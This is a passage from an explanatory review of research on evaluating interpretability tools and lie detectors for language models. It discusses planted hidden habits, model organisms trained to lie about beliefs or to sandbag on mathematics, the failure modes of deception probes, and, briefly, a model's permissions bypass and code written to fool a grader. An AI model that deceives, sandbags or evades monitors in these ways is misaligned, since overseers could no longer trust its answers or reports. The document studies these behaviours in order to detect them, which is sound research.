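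This argument works if the planted case is easier for the tool being tested. The logit lens results leave some doubt about this, because fine-tuning may have damaged the models in ways that made the lens less useful. *Pando*'s sparse autoencoders raise a similar worry, because they came from the original Gemma and may lack features for a rule the model learned later. *Pando* mixed general text into the training data to keep the models closer to the original, but this did not significantly help the white-box tools.

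An AI coding agent also spent about a day trying to improve the auditing method. It tried 78 versions, including some with sparse autoencoder features, and beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points. So the failure of the other tools is fairly strong evidence that, as commonly used, they don't show what a small fine-tuned model's decision depends on. It is weaker evidence about large models whose behaviour came from ordinary training.

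Success at finding planted rules is weaker evidence of a tool's value elsewhere. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a hidden habit, and an activation oracle finds nothing. If the oracle detects 41% of such habits and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to 13%. If it detects 16%, as with the distilled models, the chance falls only to 17%. The engineer can't know which figure applies to the bank's assistant, because nobody knows which recipe its training most resembles.

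Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models from several recipes, with the behaviour equally strong in all of them. That would at least show how much the detection rate varies. They also found that the best results generally required access to a version of the model without the planted habit. The engineer who planted the balance rule has such a version, because she planted it in a copy of the bank's ordinary assistant. But if that assistant picked up a habit during its original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

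## Can the measured effect of a prompt edit serve as the standard?

Nobody planted the savings-account denials in the bank's assistant, so there is no known rule to check an explanation against. But the engineer can edit the prompt and measure what changes, as in the reruns without the sales instruction. The measured change then serves as the label, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

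An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to score the explanations that language models give for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The paper measures precision, the share of such expectations that the model's answers confirm, and generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation covers. Generality matters because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question could be precise but of little use.

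GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country rarely eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. On tasks with two possible answers, explanations from GPT-4 and its predecessor had a precision of about 80%, and precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. The models are old, but the lack of correlation is still a good reason to measure predictions instead of asking readers how plausible an explanation is.

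A reader's wrong prediction of a model's answer doesn't prove that the model's explanation is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues told readers to fill gaps in explanations with their own knowledge, which the model may not share. For example, a model might explain that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly classify pigs as non-omnivores. A reader would expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks, but it could answer that they can't without contradicting its explanation.

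A precision of 80% also means little unless we know how well the observer would do unaided. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does. If accuracy rises from 78% to 80%, the explanation is credited with the gain of 2 percentage points.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023), an early benchmark built on this comparison, tested whether explanations helped GPT-4 predict how two small models would answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring and power-seeking. It avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because a lesson on calculus would help anyone predict a model's answers to calculus questions without revealing anything about the model. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. Averaged over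 all topics, none of the four reliably improved its predictions.

GPT-4 was able to use good explanations. In a separate test, Mills and colleagues used a simple formula as the target and wrote explanations they knew to be accurate. A vague description cut the prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's actual weights cut it to 0.16. The four methods therefore probably failed because their explanations contained little that GPT-4 could use.

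### Finding causes in real conversations

Mills and colleagues built their questions from templates. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead look for unexplained behaviour in ordinary use. Their August 2026 pipeline, CHIVE, uses AI agents to find this behaviour and test what causes it.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigating agent renamed the two parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 runs.

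CHIVE produces such results in four steps. First, the target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question to test whether an answer shows it, and this question then stays fixed. Third, an Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, the agent edits the prompt, the target answers the new version 30 times, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the fixed question to every answer. Fourth, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For evaluation data, the researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $2.

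The agent tried many other edits to Gemma's prompt:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
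| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together suggest a range and that Gemma relies on them over the arithmetic. The table supports this well, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such written explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote them and many probably leave out a cause or get one partly wrong. Even this careful explanation uses one piece of weak evidence against a rival explanation, that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to seem helpful. The agent counted the request to look for bugs as evidence against it because the error persisted, even though the request had halved the error rate.

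The labels come only from the measured effects. Each investigation yields up to four claims, each that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more, and as false if it was 15 or less. Edits with effects between these thresholds, such as the request to look for bugs, produce no claim. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought those edits were worth testing.

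The gap between 15 and 50 points protects the labels from sampling error. With 30 runs per version, an edit with no effect would show a 50-point change less than once in a thousand tries. A model classifies the answers as showing the behaviour or not, so the labels still depend partly on judgement. But its mistakes could create a 50-point effect only if its error rates differed greatly between the two versions of the prompt.

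Karvonen and colleagues then apply three filters, all of which use judge models. One removes vague mechanisms, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after almost any small edit. Another has an agent redo each edit from a description and keeps the claim only if the effect reappears. The third removes edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

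### Three tools that read activations

The researchers used these claims to test whether reading a model's activations helps an agent predict the effect of an edit. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The activation oracle answers questions about activations, the sparse autoencoder comes with a short description of each feature, and the natural-language autoencoder is trained to describe an activation in free-form text. All three had helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviours.

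None of them helped here. The table gives the AUROC on the Gemma claims for Opus and for two other agents that repeated the test:

| What the agent had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

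Using other agents also addresses a possible bias, since Claude models had both run the investigations and made the predictions. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of Gemma claims without the filters. Across different numbers of tool calls and activations read per call, Opus's AUROC differed from its AUROC with the conversation alone by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool and also found no improvement.

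The agents did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the agent lowered the probability it gave the claim from 50% to 25%, which was the right direction.

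In another case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. Xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model check for any statement that the feature caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of 479 claims (0.6%) whose edit changed the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation, not only the tokens the agent had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%.

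Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know the outcomes found some support for the link in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. So the descriptions contain some evidence, but adding it to the agent's prediction from the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because the agent could get the same evidence by reading the conversation.

This may also explain why the tools had done better in auditing games. A planted habit often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The activations reflect everything else in the prompt too, so the agent has to work out which part mattered.

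### How far the null result reaches

Anyone who can sample the model can run the edit and doesn't need to predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and call the test a proxy. People most need interpretability tools where nothing else can check the answer, so a test with known answers always differs from the intended use. The researchers argue that a tool that fails to explain simple, checkable behaviours is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones.

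That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one of the paper's authors calls the test fair but not a direct test of the best case for the tools. The author expects them to be more useful where behaviour is hard to test. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it recognises an evaluation, and a realistic scenario in which a model could kill a person is very difficult to write. CHIVE can't include such cases because it needs a prompt edit that settles the question.

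Most behaviours CHIVE finds are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues say that sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations for a tool to detect. This is possible, but they offer no evidence.

The selection of cases narrows the result further. A behaviour has to occur at least 30% of the time, and an edit has to change its rate by at least 50 points. A rare behaviour with one clear cause, such as sabotage that occurs once in a thousand conversations, would fail the screening step and so can't produce a true claim. Nor can a common behaviour with five causes that each contribute 15 points. The comparison on unfiltered claims answers only part of this objection, because the researchers applied the same thresholds there.

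The agents could read activations but not change them, so they could not use steering or activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another). Karvonen and colleagues excluded these methods because an agent that intervenes could come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore covers only three ways of reading activations, and the researchers suggest that causal claims might need access to the weights or to circuits. It is also unknown how well any method could do without running the edit.

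Defenders of these tools often say that they suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the publication, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the tool's hypothesis was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The sample is small, but these hypotheses seem to have been easy to generate without the tool.

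The most important objection for the bank's probe is that people often use tools to make claims about what a model believed. Anthropic's reports on its own models include statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", which no prompt edit tests directly. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such statements usually imply something about how an edit would change the model's behaviour. For example, this statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Their results are evidence against relying on a tool for that implied claim, but they don't show whether the tool was right about the belief.

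They advise readers to treat causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and to confirm them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend stating what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, which most of Anthropic's case studies leave out. If an activation oracle reported that the bank's assistant was hiding the fee to meet a sales target, the engineer would first ask whether someone who had read only the conversation would say the same, then remove the target from the prompt and count how often the assistant still denied the fee.

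### Edits that change more than their target

The measured effect of a prompt edit is hard to interpret if the edit changes several things at once. Deleting the sales instruction also makes the prompt shorter and less pushy. A better edit would replace the instruction with one of similar length and tone that promotes something else, such as the bank's mobile app. If the denials stop in that version too, length and tone are unlikely to be the cause.

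When CHIVE's agent edited long prompts, it sometimes accidentally changed details other than the intended one. A filter for these cases removed about a tenth of the claims, but it relies on a judge model to detect the extra changes, so some confounded edits probably remain.

Other edits are hard to isolate because one feature affects others. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen job applications and wants to know how gender affects its scores. If gender also affects which jobs people have held, applications from women will differ from those of men in more than the pronoun, so changing only "he" to "she" won't capture all the differences. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates the texts from an explicit causal model, a set of formulas that specify how each trait depends on other traits and on random noise.

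One of their three datasets consists of simulated interviews with nurses, from which a model has to predict whether the nurse has experienced violence at work. The correct label comes from this formula:

score = 0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + years + seniority) + 0.8 + noise

Every trait has a numerical code. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and department is 1 for intensive care and 2 for the psychiatric ward. The score is rounded to 0 (no violence), 1 (verbal) or 2 (physical). A female nurse in intensive care whose other five traits are all coded 1, with noise of 0.3, has a score of 0.5 − 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.6, which rounds to verbal violence. Changing only gender raises the score to 1.1, which still rounds to verbal violence. But in this causal model, gender also influences the department. If the change moves the nurse to the psychiatric ward, the score becomes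 1.6, which rounds to physical violence.

GPT-4o writes one interview for the original nurse and another for the edited version. Both interviews use the same noise, template and personal background, so only the edited trait and its consequences should differ. The reference standard is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two texts. Toker and colleagues call this difference exact because GPT-4o writes at a temperature of zero, although that setting doesn't always give identical output.

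Whether the change should propagate depends on the claim being tested. The propagated edit shows how the model's predictions differ between women and otherwise comparable men in the simulated population, including differences that come from where they work. It is the wrong edit for testing whether some component responds to the word "male", because it also changes the department. The choice resembles the one between observational and interventional Shapley values.

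The text also has to reflect the edit. Human annotators could find or infer 94.2% of the intended trait values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the dataset of job applications. On that dataset, an explanation could be marked down because of a change that GPT-4o never wrote into the text.

Toker and colleagues introduce order-faithfulness to compare methods that score importance on different scales. It is the share of comparisons in which an explanation ranks two changes in the same order as their measured effects, taken over all pairs of changes and all possible labels. Random scores would get about 0.5. Suppose changing the department raises the predicted probability of physical violence by 0.20 and changing age raises it by 0.05. An explanation that scores these changes 9 and 3 ranks them correctly, even though neither score is close to the measured effect.

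The best methods used matching. To estimate the effect of changing a trait, they find similar existing texts in which the trait has the new value and compare the model's predictions. The methods differ in how they measure similarity. Another approach has a language model rewrite the original text with the new value. These are the scores for order-faithfulness, where the average covers five tested models and all three datasets:

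| Method | Average | DeBERTa | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the same task | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Matching on predicted traits | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The winning method measures similarity using a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the tested models. Its lead is largest when the tested model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa and nearly disappears on GPT-4o, so some of its success probably comes from the similarity between the two DeBERTa models.

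Rewriting had been the best method on CEBaB, an older benchmark in which people edited short restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because language models edit as people do, changing as few words as possible, so the benchmark rewarded imitation of a human editor. LIBERTy may instead be biased toward matching, because matching draws on texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same causal model as the reference texts, while a different model, Gemini, did the rewriting. LIBERTy's texts are also much longer, which makes rewriting harder.

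Measured effects can also be informative when there is no explanation to check. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained on the simulated data, were mostly less sensitive to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models. They attribute this to safety training. But the difference could also arise because the two models never learned the data's invented patterns, and GPT-4o was more sensitive to race in the nurse interviews than any other model they tested.

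### Why planted hints are a narrow test

The most common prompt edit in research on models' self-explanations is to add or remove a hint, such as the ones Li and colleagues put into multiple-choice questions. If the edit changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Hints make labels easy to produce, but everyone knows in advance which feature to look for and which behaviour it affects.

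In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that lets another model, the simulator, predict their answers to a changed question. With planted hints, the score rose by 35 points. On one dataset, the simulator caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. With more general changes, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, the score rose by 2 points.

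The contrast between the two figures is real, although they use different scales. The first is the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is close to zero if a simulator misses nearly every case, while the second is plain accuracy. On two of the four datasets with general changes, the improvement came from the models' answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of change. Even among hints, the training worked poorly for those against an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one.

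CHIVE can find unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the cause. When the agent moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 runs.

### Training models to predict their own responses

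Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Opus. They trained Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself, so that its improvement couldn't come from a stronger investigator.

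Both models improved considerably on new investigations, including some based on a different source of conversations. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without such training. Tens of thousands of examples did not improve them beyond that, so little more of an edit's effect may be predictable without running the edit, and the three activation tools may have had little room to improve the predictions.

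The training also carried over to hints, which it had not included. One test used posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model always answered no before training. Afterwards, it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the verdict would change, and in none of the cases where it would not.

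Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to five simulators, which predicted the effects of edits. The explanations improved the weakest simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strongest, because the explanations confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had found that self-explanations help observers, but its models explained decisions about structured tables, which may be easier than explaining odd behaviour in a long conversation.

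A model might predict its own responses well because it has access to its internal state, or only because it has learned how it tends to behave. To test which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's responses as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models and planted hints, and it is not known why the results differ. Still, Llama had no access to Qwen's activations, so a method can predict the effects of edits well without reading the model's internals.

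## What can serve as the standard when the explanation is about a belief or an intention?

Anyone who can run a model can measure how editing a prompt changes its answers. The bank's probe is harder to check because it is meant to flag answers that the assistant believes are false. Most researchers in this area define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so labelling an answer a lie requires a judgement about the model's inner state.

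Suppose the assistant tells a customer that there is no withdrawal fee. At least five things could lie behind that answer:

| Source of the false answer | Does the assistant mention the fee once the sales instruction is gone? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Error: it has the wrong information | no | no |
| Role-play: it treats the prompt as a script about a pushy salesman | yes | disputed |
| Conditioned response: training taught it to deny charges whenever a prompt mentions sales | yes | no |
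| Changed belief: it takes the instruction as a sign that the bank has dropped the fee | yes | no |
| Lie: it believes there is a fee and denies it | yes | yes |

The engineer's reruns separate error from the other four, but those four all give the same result.

### Three ways to mislabel a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, and identify three problems with existing examples.

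Deceptive behaviour may involve no strategy. A stick insect fools predators with its body, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Many cases fall in between. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may intend to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it whines just as much when its owner is plainly sceptical, that supports the simpler account. Smith and colleagues think the simpler account also fits a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

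They are less sure about a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide its reason, or it might just have picked up the critical tone as a habit.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, then assured the President that the facility was secure. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI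 safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They caution that the question itself could have made the model suspicious.

Even a deliberately wrong answer can be a poor example of deception. A user asked Gemma 3 27B for a single-letter answer to a biology question and said that the right answer would help build a weapon. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which defeats any attempt to deceive.

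A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. They interpret this as a changed belief rather than obedience, partly because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, since an instruction to pretend arguably lets the model drop the pretence when questioned. But if they are right, a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be training a lie detector to flag an honest answer.

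### What it means for a model to believe something

Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. Beliefs and desires together predict actions, so an observer who knows two of the three can often infer the third. This works fairly well with animals because their main drives are known, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

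A chatbot also does little except make statements. If it contradicts itself between conversations, we can't tell from that which statement it believes. Actions would be better evidence. If the bank's assistant told a customer there was no fee but deducted it when calculating the payout, the deduction would suggest that it knew about the fee.

Some questions about belief may have no exact answer. For example, someone who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, several descriptions of a model's beliefs could predict its behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which is correct.

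### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and judge each useful but insufficient on its own. The most modest is to ignore intent and look for any statement the model believes to be false. Examples are easier to produce, but labelling them still depends on what the model believes. It's also unclear whether a detector should flag every false sentence in a story.

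Researchers can instead take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, there is little doubt about its intention. However, this method labels a deceptive answer as honest whenever the model does not write down its intention to deceive, and a detector that scores well may be detecting only the written plan. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but expect later ones to need less written reasoning.

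Another option is to train a known belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that treat it as fact. Researchers then have to check whether the training worked, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they have also trained the model to conceal the belief, asking the model about it no longer helps.

Researchers can use the actions of agents doing realistic work as evidence, but realistic behaviour has more possible causes, and current models may not deceive strategically in that setting at all. A detector trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could demonstrate it without labelled examples of strategic deception, which are missing.

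Later work shows that the labels can be unstable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked open models a question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information about how each arose, which changed about 25% of the labels. For one form of sycophancy, 46% changed, and many of the supposed lies there were probably random changes of answer.

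Detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained on the revised labels had an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors may have learned superficial patterns, or some of the labelled lies may not have been lies.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build a better standard. They first surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms that other researchers had used to study lying or hidden behaviour, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

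For three families of models, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only the behaviour. One set underperformed on tests unless given a password, and its developers had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Three more families came with evidence that a learned habit could also explain, such as apt hints about a secret word that never appeared in training. The strongest case was a family trained to assume that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. But when Cooney and colleagues tried new prompts, the version trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

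Llama 3.3 70B, on which many of these organisms are based, also gives unreliable answers about itself. Without any special training, it produced confessions to four of AuditBench's hidden habits in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms from two newer Qwen models that write out their reasoning. The organisms covered seven hidden behaviours, including inventing citations, assuming the user's gender and deliberately failing at mathematics in English. For each behaviour, the researchers described it in a system prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model clean up the responses, and then trained the Qwen model on them without the system prompt.

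When asked to translate a sentence into French, one model organism reasoned that the user was female and used feminine word endings. When the user asked whether it believed she was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, then replied that it had no such information.

The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, the models might still have been repeating it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore also tested two of the behaviours on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but the prompt did not ask about it. The gender model organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. The mathematics model organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

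### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The models ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors in the study tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

Three of the detectors use activations or output probabilities. The Apollo probe, from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads activations from the answer itself. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model replies to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of yes and no. The table gives median scores on the prompted lies and on the organisms' trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance:

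| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a judge model that read the whole transcript including the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

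The two measures together suggest that thresholds account for part of the failure. An AUROC of 0.75 means the Apollo probe ranked a lie above an honest answer in three out of four pairs. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because nearly all the answers fell on the same side of the threshold, which had been set on ordinary text.

Fine-tuning doesn't explain every drop. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt instead, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51). These two detectors apparently don't work on this sort of lie, however it is produced. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

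Thresholds also affected an earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary responses. The probe averages its token scores over each response, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of the averages for ordinary responses exceed. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the value that 1% of single-token scores exceeded. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset to 73.2%, with the same probe and labels.

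### Verifying a belief is already lie detection

To show that a model organism is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected, and it favours any detector that uses the same evidence as that method. This problem is similar to incorporation bias in medical research.

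Suppose a model lies 100 times and its written reasoning reveals what it actually believes in 60 of those cases. The filter keeps only those 60. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 57 of them but would have caught none of the other 40, so its measured sensitivity is 95% and its real sensitivity is 57%. A probe that catches 65% of the lies in both groups has a measured sensitivity of 65%, far below the judge's, even though it catches more of the 100 lies.

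Cooney and colleagues accept that their judge's 0.82 is partly due to this selection. The filter may also help the probes, because a belief that shows up in the reasoning could be easier to find in the activations. Nobody knows how large either effect is, since measuring them would require labelled lies that left no trace in the reasoning.

A few months later, improved probes performed much better on the same kind of organism. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) count a model as believing a statement if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once a specific pressure is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a falsehood. The labels depended mainly on whether a statement contradicted something earlier in the conversation,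 so labelling required no special knowledge of the model.

They then tested the probes on seven of the earlier organisms and a new one. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The probes could usually distinguish one organism's false denial of a hidden goal from another organism's truthful denial of the same goal in the same words. The weak results of June 2026 were therefore partly due to weak detectors.

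Hollinsworth and colleagues still used the same kind of filter on their labels, keeping only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning and honest denials that it had not flagged. They removed the reasoning before applying the probes, but this did not undo the selection. Asking the model a question about its truthfulness and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. Model organisms whose lies are this easy to detect may be poor stand-ins for a model that is good at hiding something.

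The one clear failure was on the organism that underperforms at mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe in that context that it has the hidden goal. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The score might not have risen, so the result gives their account some support. But the example also put evidence of the behaviour in the context, which turned the test into the kind the probes were trained for. Cooney and colleagues had found their strongest evidence of belief in this type of organism, so two reasonable standards give different answers about it. No result can show that a probe is wrong if high scores are credited to the probe but low scores are blamed on the label.

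### Perfect aliasing

Even when the truth is known exactly, a probe's training data may not determine what it measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
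|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, because the model is honest in those. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are then the same on every example, so a probe trained to read the truth would be identical to one trained to read the prescribed answer. The training labels therefore can't establish which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

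The two readings come apart on rival trials. Say that the probe scores two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 at 0.1 and 0.3, and two with a secret bit of 0 at 0.2 and 0.8. As a truth detector, it ought to score the 1s higher, and it does so in one of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.25. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it ought to score the other two trials higher, and it does so in the remaining three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Every pair that counts against one reading counts in favour of the other, and a tie counts as half for each. On rival trials, therefore:

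AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

This follows from the labels alone and holds for any model. An AUROC close to 0 for the truth is also an AUROC close to 1 for the answer the model was supposed to give, so it does not prove that a deceptive model has hidden or erased what it knows.

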